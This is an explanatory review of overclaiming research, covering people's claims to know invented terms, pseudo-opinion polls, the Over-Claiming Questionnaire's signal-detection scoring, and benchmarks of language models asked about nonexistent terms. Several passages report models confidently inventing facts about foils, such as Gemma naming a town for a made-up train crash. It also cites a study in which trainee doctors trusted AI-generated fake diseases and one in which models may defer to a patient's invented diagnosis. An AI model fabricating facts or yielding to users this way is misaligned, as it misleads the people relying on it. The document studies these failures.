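# Overclaiming: how people and language models claim to know terms that do not exist

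## What overclaiming is and why invented items reveal it

Overclaiming is claiming to know or be familiar with something that does not exist. Psychologists study it by mixing invented names and terms into a list of real ones and asking people which they know. Since 2023, AI researchers have asked language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about invented terms for much the same reason.

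In one experiment by the psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning, 100 people rated how well they knew 15 terms from personal finance. Twelve were real, such as inflation and home equity. The researchers had made up the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, the people who thought they knew most about finance were the most likely to claim they knew the made-up terms.

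Dunning has since tried something similar on a chatbot. In a talk printed in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Dunning and Patton, 2026), he describes asking the University of Michigan's version of ChatGPT what people mean by a phrase he had just made up, "You should try to eat the taco upside down". The chatbot called it a playful suggestion that sometimes turns up in social media memes, and added that it could be a metaphor for looking at familiar things in a new way.

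The taco is a mild example, since anyone can get some sense out of those words. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a test built from 62,411 invented terms and names, provides a stronger one. Jung and Gonen asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, where the "Delta Air train crash" happened. Their software had assembled that name from pieces of real event names. Gemma placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name, the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

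### Why an invented item works

Most of what people say about their own knowledge is hard to check. If someone claims to know a good deal about mortgages, a researcher has to test them and then decide how much counts as a good deal. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) reviewed the usual ways of detecting people who flatter themselves and found problems with each. Some questionnaires ask whether the respondent ever swears, but a person who answers "never" may be boasting or may be telling the truth. Comparing people's self-ratings with a test score is more convincing, but it requires two measurements, and the test is slow and expensive.

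An invented item removes the need to test what people actually know, because nobody can know what annualized credit is. The right answer is fixed before anyone fills in the questionnaire. *Preliminary Evidence of the Role of Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Enhancement* makes the same point about made-up words such as "triannic", which are unknowable by definition. Jung and Gonen apply the rule to language models. Any information that a model provides about a nonexistent concept is false or unfounded.

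This method depends on the item not existing, which is hard to guarantee. Jung and Gonen generated 109,573 candidates and searched for each one in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They discarded 31,001 (28%) because the phrase was already in use. A later web search on a sample of 2,260 of the remaining candidates flagged another 4.6% as existing, though excluding those barely changed the results. A few such mistakes matter little in a benchmark with thousands of items, but in a questionnaire with three invented terms, one that turns out to exist makes up a third of the evidence.

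Researchers call invented items foils and existing ones real items. Claiming to know a real item is a hit, and claiming to know a foil is a false alarm. Denying knowledge of a real item is a miss, and denying knowledge of a foil is a correct rejection. The questionnaire that Paulhus and colleagues used has 150 items in ten categories, such as fine arts and physical sciences, and three of every 15 items are foils made to look plausible in their category.

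The real items hide the foils and also help show whether a person can tell real terms from invented ones. Suppose two people each claim one of the three finance foils, but one claims all twelve real terms and the other only four. They have the same number of false alarms, but the first person can tell real terms from invented ones fairly well, while the second claims a third of each, as expected from answering at random. A person who claims no terms at all raises no false alarms but shows no knowledge either. Similarly, Jung and Gonen found that the models that most often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

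### Four things that look alike

A false alarm shows that a claim is wrong, but not how the person came to make it. The Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming*, an introduction to the method, treats any claim to know a foil as self-enhancement, or inflating one's own image. Self-enhancement is one possible explanation, but at least four different things can lead someone to make such a claim.

**Lying to impress.** Wray Herbert, who wrote the Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge*, grew up with a habitual overclaimer and "just called him a liar". Overclaiming probably is lying in some cases. *Liar liar when stakes are higher* (2020) studied 259 people and found more overclaiming in a job-selection assessment than in a research assessment. People's memories seem unlikely to get worse when a job is at stake, so at least some of the difference looks deliberate.

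People who overclaim may sincerely feel that they have met the term. A name can seem familiar for no good reason, and the British Psychological Society suggests, in its account of the finance research, that people who feel like experts are more likely to take such ambiguous cues as signs that they have seen the name before. The main evidence comes from *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015), which also contains the finance experiment. Some participants were told beforehand that some of the items were fictitious, which would give a bluffer a reason to be careful. People who rated their own knowledge highly still overclaimed more than the others did, and the warning did not weaken that relationship.

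Herbert concludes that the claims are mistaken and not dishonest. The experiment supports the slightly narrower conclusion that a wish to impress does not explain the *link* between feeling expert and overclaiming. Some participants may still have been bluffing. But Science Friday's *Do Know-It-Alls Really Know It All?* (2015) wrongly emphasized pretence over error when it introduced the same study to radio listeners by saying that self-perceived experts "feign" knowledge.

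People can sometimes guess what an invented term would mean from its parts. One invented term in PhantomBench is "levamisole dermatitis". Someone who knows that levamisole is a drug and that dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin will probably, and reasonably, infer that the term means a skin reaction to the drug. They overclaim if they say "Yes, I know that condition", but not if they present the meaning as a guess, as in "It sounds like a skin reaction to levamisole". Jung and Gonen make roughly the same distinction and do not penalize a model for guessing from a term's parts. Researchers cannot make this distinction with a questionnaire that only collects ratings of how familiar a term is.

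People may recognize a made-up term because a source misinformed them. Bixonimania is a fake disease that appeared in hoax preprints (papers posted online before any journal has reviewed them). According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited those preprints as legitimate sources in an article for the journal Cureus, which was retracted after the hoax came out. If the three had read what they cited, they really were familiar with the term, and their mistake was believing that the disease exists. A language model can also mislead people this way. Yamashita (2026), writing for the Japanese outlet ITmedia, describes a study from Lille University Hospital, *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*, in which 44% of trainee doctors trusted nonexistent diseases that an AI had generated.

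When the respondent is a model, the person asking may mislead it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) has a language model read a medical case and rank the five most likely diagnoses, while the patient expresses a belief about what is wrong. In one condition, the patient believes they have a made-up disease, such as "Avernex syndrome". A model that added Avernex syndrome to its list might be giving way to the patient, which is a different failing from claiming to know the disease. A question that presupposes the item exists, such as "When was X discovered?", applies a milder form of the same pressure.

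Psychologists have not settled how much each of these contributes. *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence* notes that a test of the most prominent explanations found no strong evidence for any single one. Overclaiming may not even be a form of overconfidence. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, and suggests that a third factor, perhaps a feeling of knowing, may produce both.

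### Hallucination and abstention

A language model is an AI system trained to predict what comes next in a text, and a chatbot builds its answer by repeating this prediction. When a model fluently states something false or unfounded as fact, the output is usually called a hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use "confabulation" for the same thing. Hallucination is a much wider category than overclaiming, which covers only accounts of things that don't exist. A wrong birth date for a real person, for example, is a hallucination but not overclaiming.

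Some writers prefer other terms. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* (2024) discusses a proposal by Hicks, Humphries and Slater to call these outputs "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that disregards accuracy. Dunning prefers "confabulation", the psychologists' term for producing a reasonable answer that may be made up, and he thinks people do this too, even when ego isn't involved. The terms imply different explanations, since "bullshit" likens the model more to a person who wants to impress than to one who honestly thinks the term is familiar, as "confabulation" does.

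The desirable response to a foil is to abstain, which means declining to answer, saying that the term is unknown or questioning whether it exists. Jung and Gonen count a reply as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, suggests that the user meant another term, asks for context or guesses at the meaning from the word's parts. They also count replies that decline to give a date or a place but still treat the thing as real, so a model can abstain by their definition while fully accepting that the foil exists. Of the 64 abstaining replies they read by hand, 17% included a false claim about a related matter.

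### Rating familiarity and writing an explanation

People in overclaiming studies usually give a number, while models usually have to write something, which commits them to more. On the scale that Paulhus and colleagues used, 0 means "never heard of it" and 6 means "know it very well", and any rating above 0 for an invented item is overclaiming. A person who circles 1 is perhaps claiming only that the term sounds vaguely familiar, and might well have no answer if asked for a definition. Gemma made a more specific claim when it named a town.

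Questions about invented terms also differ in how strongly they imply that the term exists. "Have you heard of X?" allows for a no, whereas "What does X mean?" assumes that X means something. Across six widely used models, Jung and Gonen found that 16.2% of replies accepted the invented concept when the question was about its existence, and 33.4% when it was about its meaning. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from 2026, showed a wider gap on a smaller set of invented terms, with rates of 6% and 42%. So a model will often deny that a term exists but explain it when asked what it means.

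The existence question is the closest equivalent to a familiarity rating for models, but the match is loose. Dunning reports that 83% of the students in one of his studies expressed some knowledge of legal-psychological concepts that his team had made up. Comparing that figure with the 33.4% doesn't show that students overclaim more than models do. It is safer to compare groups of people on the same questionnaire, or models on the same prompts.

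Such comparisons can help answer whether knowing a field, or believing that one knows it, makes overclaiming more likely. This question connects the research on people with the research on models. Someone who knows finance thoroughly should notice that "annualized credit" is not a real term, but their knowledge also makes it easier to guess what the term might mean and gives them a reason to assume they have seen it before.

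*Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) reports that among people, true experts overclaim less and self-perceived experts overclaim more. Dunning's 83% figure complicates this finding, because those students had just finished a course in psychology and law and had presumably learned something from it, yet they claimed the invented concepts far more often than students in a comparison class.

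For models, the closest counterpart to studying a field is extra training on its texts, which has had mixed results so far. In PhantomBench, one medical model accepted invented medical terms much less often than the general model it was compared with, but another accepted them more often. The counterpart to believing oneself an expert is less clear, and PhantomBench does not measure it.

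## From fictitious survey questions to a scored questionnaire, 1940s to 2003

Pollsters asked the public about invented items decades before psychologists built a test around them, but they asked for opinions rather than ratings of familiarity. In 1947 the reporter Sam Gill described in the magazine Tide how people had responded to questions about the "Metallic Metals Act", a law he had made up. According to Gizmodo, about 70% of them picked one of the opinions offered. Most of these people said the individual states should deal with the matter, and only about 4% said the act had no value.

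The 70% figure is hard to trust. Gill never revealed how he chose his respondents, and another retelling puts the share with an opinion at 60%. He also offered respondents a list of ready-made opinions, which made it easy to give one.

Better evidence came in 1978, when George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* (2017) gives the wording as "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed". Asked whether they agreed or disagreed, 33% of respondents took a side, and they split almost evenly. Researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions, or nonattitudes.

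The Washington Post repeated the question in 1995, changing it only to attribute the call for repeal to President Clinton. This time 43% gave an opinion. The president's name may have raised the figure, but it's hard to say how much because the two polls were 17 years apart and sampled different populations. The name had a clearer effect on which side people took. Brookings reports that Democrats agreed with Clinton about repealing the act and Republicans did not.

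### When people may say "don't know"

Bishop's respondents could say they had no opinion, but the question did not suggest it. When interviewers offered "no opinion" as an answer, the share of people who gave a view on the act fell from about a third to about a tenth, so most people who would otherwise have given a pseudo-opinion did not give one when they had an easy way to decline.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a similar drop in national surveys that asked about the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act. Without the extra option, 26% to 31% of people gave opinions. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review written for a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, describes both acts as extremely obscure legislation, though researchers often count them among fictitious laws. Someone could have read about the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulations,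 so an opinion on it was not necessarily unfounded, unlike an opinion on the fictitious Public Affairs Act.

In survey research, a filter is a question that invites people to opt out, and some filters are stronger than others. *The filter question* quotes Bishop's examples, which range from the weak "Do you have an opinion on this or not?" to asking whether people have already heard or read enough about the issue to have an opinion. A person with a vague feeling about a law can honestly say yes to the weak version and no to the strong one.

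In 1986 Bishop's team published a further series of split-ballot experiments, in which randomly chosen parts of a sample get different versions of a question. The rate of pseudo-opinions again depended on the form and content of the question and on how interviewers handled a "don't know". Bishop later invented a "1995 Social Security Reform Act", and 22% to 25% of people gave an opinion on repealing it, according to Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion*. We can't generalize much from any of these percentages without knowing how respondents could avoid answering.

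Filters also change who gives pseudo-opinions. On ordinary survey questions, people who did not finish high school typically fail to answer two to three times as often as people with a college education. Smith notes in *Educated Don't Knows* that this pattern reverses for fictitious and very obscure laws, on which the less educated were more likely to give an opinion. When the question included a filter, the difference nearly disappeared: it was 1.6 percentage points for the Monetary Control Act, 0.1 for the Agricultural Trade Act and 1.2 (in the opposite direction) for the Public Affairs Act. If less educated people had simply been more confused about which laws exist, some of the difference should have remained. The result fits better with another of Smith's suggestions, that they felt more pressure to hide what they took to be their own ignorance.

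### Guessing at a meaning, or just answering

The political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews with the same American voters from 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them had switched sides on an issue from one interview to the next, while the totals for and against hardly changed. Converse concluded that a large part of the public had no view on these issues and was choosing answers at random. Later authors call this explanation of pseudo-opinions the mental coin flip.

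Schuman and Presser thought that people guess what an unfamiliar name means and then give an honest opinion about the thing they have imagined. Nearly two thirds of those with an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act supported it, whereas random answers should have divided them about equally. Many also made remarks during the interview as they tried to work out what the act was. Smith reconstructs similar reasoning for the Monetary Control Act, in which people who really do favor curbing inflation mistakenly assume from the name that the act must be about curbing inflation, and so they favor the act.

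Smith also gives two other reasons people offer pseudo-opinions. Some confuse the invented law with a real one, though this seems to be rare, and others have no idea what the question is about and guess to avoid admitting it. The party split over Clinton's supposed position is a case of imputed meaning with a very strong clue, since Democrats and Republicans could answer based on their opinion of the president without knowing anything about the act.

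In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) studied the question in Britain (this is not the Smith who wrote the American reviews). Between 10% and 15% of the public gave opinions on policy issues that did not exist. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so. People who knew more about politics were less likely to, although this relationship was weaker. Interest made a bigger difference when people were asked about it before the invented issue. Perhaps people who have just claimed to follow politics closely find it awkward to have nothing to say.

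Sturgis and Smith's result fits the American finding about education better than their contrast between the two suggests. Less educated Americans and less knowledgeable Britons both gave more pseudo-opinions. The British study adds that being interested in a subject can have the opposite effect from knowing about it. Since interested people tend to know more, a survey that measured only interest or only knowledge could easily have missed this.

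These results have been taken as evidence for imputed meaning, but correlations of this kind don't show what respondents were thinking. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, tried to test this more directly by timing responses. They reasoned that people who work out what an unfamiliar name might mean take longer to answer than people who want to get through the survey. They also objected to the argument that uneven splits between answers show that respondents thought about the question. Lazy respondents don't necessarily choose at random, and if many of them agree with whatever they read, the answers will be uneven even if nobody has thought about the question.

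The data came from an online survey in Germany in August 2019. In one part, 1,288 people aged 18 to 69 were asked whether their opinion of each of 14 organizations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight of the organizations were real, including Greenpeace and the United Nations, and six were made up. A random half of the participants saw a "don't know" button. The other half could skip a question by clicking "continue", but nobody told them so.

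| Invented organization | Gave an opinion, no "don't know" button | Gave an opinion, with the button |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 85% | 64% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert Schmaar Foundation | 39% | 8% |

The rates without the button are among the highest in this literature, and they probably include many people who did not realize that they could skip. The differences between the organizations are more informative, because they would be smaller if people were answering without reading the names. A person can guess what an Environmental Court does and whether they would like it, but can infer almost nothing from the name of the Herbert Schmaar Foundation.

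But people who gave opinions did so quickly. An answer took about three seconds on average, and nine out of ten took less than 5.25 seconds. For each second someone took beyond their own average, they were about one percentage point less likely to give an opinion. People who were slower overall also gave fewer opinions, by three or four percentage points per second. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people pick up on the clues in a name automatically, without the deliberation that Schuman and Presser had in mind.

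The button made no difference to the relationship between speed and pseudo-opinions. If participants with no opinion had taken longer only because they were looking for a way to skip, the relationship should have appeared only in the group without the button. A bigger limitation is that hardly anyone answered slowly. The probability of an opinion starts to rise again among the slowest people, so a few may have been deliberating. Three seconds also seems plenty of time to decide that an environmental court is a good idea, so the timing is evidence against laborious guessing but not against quick guessing.

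### From opinions to familiarity

Someone who approves of the Environmental Court may only mean that they would approve of a court like that, which is not quite a claim to know it. Overclaiming requires a claim to know, so a researcher has to ask people whether they are familiar with the court.

In a 1972 consumer survey, Derek Phillips and Kevin Clancy asked people how familiar they were with a set of consumer-related items, none of which existed, and added up the ratings. Paulhus and colleagues credit them with the term "over-claiming". Because the list included no real items, it could not measure what people actually knew.

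Few researchers took up the idea over the next twenty years. Donna Randall and Maria Fernandes counted claims to know nonexistent items in a 1991 study of business ethics, as a check on people who made their own conduct sound better than it was. In 1992 Keith Stanovich and Anne Cunningham gave people a list of authors, half of them made up, and subtracted the rate at which people claimed to know the fake authors from the rate for the real ones. They wanted a clean measure of how much people read, so they treated the false claims as noise and did not study them separately.

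### The Over-Claiming Questionnaire

Delroy Paulhus and Nadine Bruce presented a questionnaire in 1990 that measures both things at once. They took most of their real items from the appendix of *Cultural Literacy*, a 1988 book in which E. D. Hirsch listed about 4,600 names and terms that an educated American ought to recognize. They sorted these items into eight academic categories, from fine arts to life sciences, and added popular culture and consumer products to make ten. Each category has 12 real items and 3 foils, for a total of 120 real items and 30 foils. Respondents rate each one from 0 to 6.

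*Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) reproduces the page for physical sciences with the foils marked. The real items include the Manhattan Project, plate tectonics and hydroponics. The foils are "cholarine", "ultralipid" and "plates of parallax". The questionnaire has no time limit, but nobody in the study needed more than 15 minutes for the 150 items.

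Scoring starts with the hit rate, H, which is the share of the 120 real items that the respondent claims to know, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the same share for the 30 foils. It then uses signal detection theory, a method for analyzing how people tell a signal from noise. The theory assumes that every item feels familiar to some degree, and that familiarity follows one bell curve for real items and another for foils. The curves overlap, but real items feel more familiar on average. The theory also assumes that the respondent claims to know every item whose familiarity exceeds a certain threshold.

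Accuracy, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, and bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. Likewise, z(0.8) is about 0.84, z(0.2) about −0.84 and z(0.95) about 1.64.

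The formulas follow from placing the center of the foils' curve at 0, the center of the real items' curve at d′ and the threshold at k. The share of foils above the threshold is F, so z(F) = −k. The real items' curve has the same shape but lies d′ further to the right, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. The midpoint between the curves is d′/2, and the distance from there to the threshold is k − d′/2, which equals −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

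With this formula, a high c means a strict threshold and therefore few claims. Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign so that a high score means more claiming.

Suppose respondent A claims 96 of the 120 real items and 6 of the 30 foils, and respondent B claims 114 and 15.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96/120 = 0.80 | 6/30 = 0.20 | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0 |
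| B | 114/120 = 0.95 | 15/30 = 0.50 | 1.64 − 0 = 1.64 | 0.82 |

B looks much better informed if we count only the real items. But B also claims to know half of the foils, and after the formula corrects for this, the two are almost equally good at telling real items from invented ones. The difference is that B needs less familiarity with an item to say yes. Someone can therefore be both accurate and biased. For example, a well-read person might recognize nearly every real author on a list and also claim to recognize a few who don't exist.

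Paulhus and colleagues consider the number of foils a person claims to know the most intuitive measure of overclaiming, but they prefer c for two reasons. False-alarm rates often rise with hit rates, so a simple count partly reflects what people know. The count also uses only a fifth of the answers, although a person who exaggerates on foils should also exaggerate on some real items. They obtained similar results with the false-alarm rate after statistically controlling for the hit rate.

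Paulhus and Harms offer a simpler pair of scores, H − F for accuracy and H + F for bias. The choice of score can matter for individuals. By H − F, A scores 0.60 and B only 0.45, so A is clearly more accurate, but by d′ they are nearly level. This is because d′ changes more between 80% and 95% than over a step of the same size near the middle of the scale. Across a whole group the choice hardly mattered, since both kinds of accuracy score predicted IQ about equally well.

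The rating scale adds one more step. So far a claim has meant any rating above 0, but someone could equally well count only ratings above 1, or above 2, and so on up to 5. The researchers calculate d′ and c at all six cutoffs and average the results. (At the strict end, many people claim no foils at all. This is a nuisance, because z(0) is minus infinity, and researchers who use d′ generally adjust such rates slightly.)

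A and B are both far better at telling real items from foils than real students are. In the first of the 2003 studies, the overall hit rate was 44% and the false-alarm rate was 25%, counting every rating above 0 as a claim. A person with those rates would have a d′ of about 0.52 and a reversed c of about −0.41. These students claimed a quarter of the foils even though their threshold was somewhat strict by the model's measure.

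### The pilot and the four studies of 2003

Paulhus and Bruce tried the questionnaire on 44 students. Accuracy correlated .48 with scores on an IQ test, and bias correlated .40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Paulhus and Harms report weak correlations for the other two pairings, .14 between bias and IQ and .08 between accuracy and self-rated knowledge. The students who thought they knew a lot were barely better than the others at recognizing what was real. These numbers are rough because the sample was so small, and the true correlation behind the .40 could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .6.

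Scores in the pilot were also stable over eight weeks, with correlations between first and second attempts of .76 for accuracy and .80 for bias. People who overclaimed in one category tended to overclaim in the others. This held when the researchers reversed the rating scale for one of the categories, so a habit of choosing high numbers can't alone explain it.

Paulhus and colleagues then set out to show that the bias score measures self-enhancement. Most of their results are standardized regression coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations. Each describes how bias relates to another measure among people of equal accuracy.

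In Study 1, 137 psychology students at a Canadian university formed 30 groups of four or five strangers. The groups met for 20 minutes a week over seven weeks, and afterwards the members rated themselves and one another. Students with higher bias scores scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire (.35) and on a scale of self-deceptive enhancement (.30), which is meant to detect exaggerations that people believe. The other members of their groups also saw them as more inclined to brag and act egotistically (.35). This last correlation is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on what the students wrote about themselves.

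The researchers also compared bias with the strongest competing measure, the gap between people's self-ratings and their IQ scores or ratings from others. Bias predicted narcissism and bragging at least as well as these gaps did. Accuracy predicted IQ (.52). The article's subtitle describes measuring self-enhancement "independent of ability", which is a little too strong, because bias also had a small but statistically significant link with IQ (.17).

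Bias was unrelated to scores on an impression management scale, which measures how much people deliberately try to look good to others. The authors concluded that overclaiming is mainly self-deception when nothing is at stake, and they changed the stakes in their next two studies.

Study 2 tested whether a warning would reduce overclaiming. The researchers gave 239 students a shorter, 90-item version, projecting the items on a screen one at a time and reading them aloud. The cover page told some students that some of the items did not exist and told the others only that some were very difficult. Warned students overclaimed less, though the effect was modest (.19). Narcissistic students overclaimed more (.26), and the warning reduced their claims by about as much as everyone else's. The 2015 experiment on self-perceived expertise used a warning in a similar way.

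The comparison is flawed because the researchers excluded warned students who had not noticed the warning, but could not exclude equally inattentive students from the unwarned group. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from attentiveness rather than the warning. When asked about the warning, narcissistic students were more likely to say they remembered it, apparently whether or not they had received it, so they may have been overclaiming that too.

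Study 3 tested what happens when people try to look good. In a class exercise on faking, 76 students answered one 30-item version of the questionnaire honestly, then tried to make as positive an impression as possible on another. Bias rose considerably, even though the students knew that the lists contained foils and that their answers were anonymous. So people can overclaim on purpose, but we can't tell from the score whether a particular person is doing so.

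Students always answered honestly before faking, because faking first tends to spoil later honest answers. Some of the increase could therefore come from repetition. The authors reply that repetition effects in other research are about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.80 in their own study. But the 0.80 is for a personality questionnaire that the students also faked. The reported test result for overclaiming implies an effect of about 0.5, which is still too large for repetition alone to explain.

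Narcissism correlated with bias at .21 in the honest condition and .17 in the faking condition. The authors used a standard adjustment for their shortened questionnaires to estimate that longer ones would have produced correlations of .34 and .29.

In Study 4 the researchers examined a dispute over whether it is healthy to think too well of oneself, as Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown had argued in 1988. This time 157 students filled in the questionnaire at home and were told not to look anything up. Each student also had two people who knew them well, mostly friends and relatives, rate how well adjusted they were. Students who overclaimed more reported higher self-esteem (.30) and more resilience (.25), but their raters did not see them as better adjusted than other students (−.11, not statistically significant). The relationship with self-esteem shrank to .16 after the researchers took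 account of narcissism and self-deceptive enhancement.

The four studies give fair evidence that bias is related to self-enhancement, at least among Canadian students. But the coefficients are mostly between .2 and .35, which leaves most of the variation between people unexplained, and Paulhus and colleagues already had preliminary evidence that a general memory bias accounts for some of it. They also kept the foils that "worked", meaning those that helped to separate narcissists from other people. A score based on foils chosen this way will tend to correlate with narcissism, so a different set might have given a weaker result.

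Some foils may instead draw false alarms from people who know a little about the subject. The authors note that "cholarine" could attract respondents who have heard of chlorine, including those who take it for a misprint, while someone who has never heard of chlorine has no reason to claim it.

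## What a claim to know an invented item reflects: vanity, faking, memory or curiosity

If some people claim to know "cholarine" because they half-remember chlorine, their scores measure something other than vanity. *What does overclaiming represent?* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) answers that it depends, and lists four possible explanations for a high score: unconscious self-enhancement, deliberate impression management, careless answering and real knowledge of the subject.

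Another suggestion is that curious people learn so many names that an invented one easily reminds them of something. These explanations make different predictions.

| If people claim foils because they... | then overclaiming should... |
|---|---|
| sincerely think too well of themselves | go with narcissism and other self-flattery, even when nothing is at stake |
| want to impress someone | rise when a claim could pay off, especially on topics the audience cares about |
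| answer without reading | go with low effort, and with claiming real and invented items at similar rates |
| find new things familiar too easily | occur without any motive, mainly on foils that resemble real terms |
| have read widely and remember it vaguely | go with curiosity and education |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Memory and curiosity fit together particularly well, since curious people who read widely would half-remember many words and, if their memory is lax, would mistake a new word for one of them.

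### Vanity, honesty and curiosity

Paulhus and colleagues found a link with narcissism in 2003, but later studies found a weaker link or none. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports no relationship with the dark triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Overclaimers were also no more willing to take risks than other people.

In an online survey of 798 students at a German university, bias was unrelated to narcissism (−.01) and to self-deceptive enhancement (.03), which measures exaggerations that people believe, but it correlated .35 with impression management, which measures deliberate attempts to look good. This is the reverse of the 2003 result.

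The German students also answered 30 knowledge questions and said how sure they were of each answer. Those who were more confident than their results justified tended to overclaim more (a correlation of .26). The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies that could explain why many measures rise and fall together. No factor accounted for overclaiming, whereas a single factor should have accounted for overclaiming, overconfidence and flattering self-descriptions if they all came from one wish to look good. Overclaiming did correlate with scores on the knowledge questions (.38), slightly more than with any of the self-flattery scales, as we would expect if knowing more gave people more to confuse.

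Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2017), in *Openness to (reporting) experiences that we never had*, tested personality more broadly, in four studies with six samples and a meta-analysis. They expected overclaimers to score high on openness to experience, which includes curiosity about ideas and art, and low on honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. Every study supported the prediction about openness, but none supported the one about honesty-humility. When they compared several mechanisms at once, the best explanation was that people overclaim because of the knowledge they have accumulated through curiosity and, to a lesser extent, formal education.

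Overclaiming isn't linked to honesty-humility, which is evidence that overclaimers aren't dishonest in general. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the trait is usually measured by self-report, and dishonest people can claim to be honest. But they have little reason to do so in anonymous research.

The evidence for curiosity is less consistent than the 2017 studies suggest. Openness had almost no correlation with overclaiming among the German students (.02), although the survey measured openness with only five questions. Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2023) report in *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* that Goecke and colleagues studied 897 children in Germany and found no strong evidence linking overclaiming to honesty-humility, cognitive ability or creative engagement. Goecke and colleagues recommend studying overclaiming as a matter of metacognition, or how well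 people judge what they know.

Age differences also count against explaining overclaiming by accumulated knowledge. Adults have had far more time than children to collect half-remembered words. Yet in a study of 94 children aged 5 to 10, which Jerrim and colleagues also describe, overclaiming declined with age, and even the 10-year-olds exaggerated more than adults did. Adults may also be better at noticing when a memory is vague, or young children may overclaim for other reasons.

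The kind of curiosity a person has may matter. In *Inquisitive but not discerning*, Zedelius, Gross and Schooler (2022) link deprivation curiosity, the urge to relieve the discomfort of not knowing something, to excessive openness to inaccurate information. A person who mainly wants to relieve that discomfort might well accept a vague sense of familiarity as an answer. A general openness scale would not separate such people from those who simply enjoy learning.

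### When a job is at stake

None of these studies gave people much reason to lie. Two earlier studies gave people an imagined reason, but their results differed on whether overclaiming reveals faking. In 2011 Bing and colleagues had students complete an academic questionnaire as part of a pretend application to a university, and those who overclaimed also tended to fake. In 2015 Feeney and Goffin used academic items with people who were pretending to apply for a retail job, and found hardly any connection between overclaiming and faking.

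Dunlop's team suggested in *Liar liar when stakes are higher* that applicants exaggerate when they want the job and think the claim will help them get it. Knowing academic terms could plausibly help someone get into a university, but it is unlikely to help them get a job in a shop.

The team began with 519 real applicants for firefighting jobs in Western Australia, who rated their knowledge of real and invented items about firefighting. Bias correlated .24 with a social desirability scale, which asks about virtues that few people have, and .23 with how often applicants chose the most flattering extreme answer on a personality test. Interviewers later rated how much 134 of the applicants promoted themselves or tried to ingratiate themselves, and these ratings correlated .21 with bias.

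The correlations are weak, and nobody knows how the same applicants would have answered with no job on offer. In the *Supplemental Materials for Study 1*, applicants who overclaimed more also described themselves as slightly more sincere (.10) and fair (.12). Either they were exaggerating on both questionnaires, or overclaiming has little to do with insincerity. Bias also correlated .18 with inquisitiveness, so curiosity could explain part of the result even among job applicants.

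In the second study, 252 people answered everything twice, once honestly and once as if they were applying to be an accounts clerk, with the order varied between people. They exaggerated more when "applying", with bias rising by 0.75 standard deviations on topics relevant to the job and by 0.43 on irrelevant ones.

The researchers also measured how far each person's personality answers shifted between the two conditions. People whose answers shifted more in a flattering direction also overclaimed more job-relevant knowledge when applying (.39), but not when answering honestly (−.02). Overclaiming scores from an ordinary anonymous study therefore seem almost useless for predicting who will fake when they have a reason to.

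Asking people to imagine a job application is close to telling them to fake, so the third study offered real money. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, first completed a questionnaire for research. Three weeks later they could apply for a well-paid task that supposedly required knowledge of politics. Among the 259 who completed every stage, bias on the political items was 0.38 standard deviations higher in the application than in the questionnaire.

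Some of this increase may be innocent, because the application repeated the political foils from the first questionnaire and people may have recognized them. The researchers anticipated this and worded the lowest answer to include items people had heard of but knew nothing about. That wording only helps people who remember where they saw the name.

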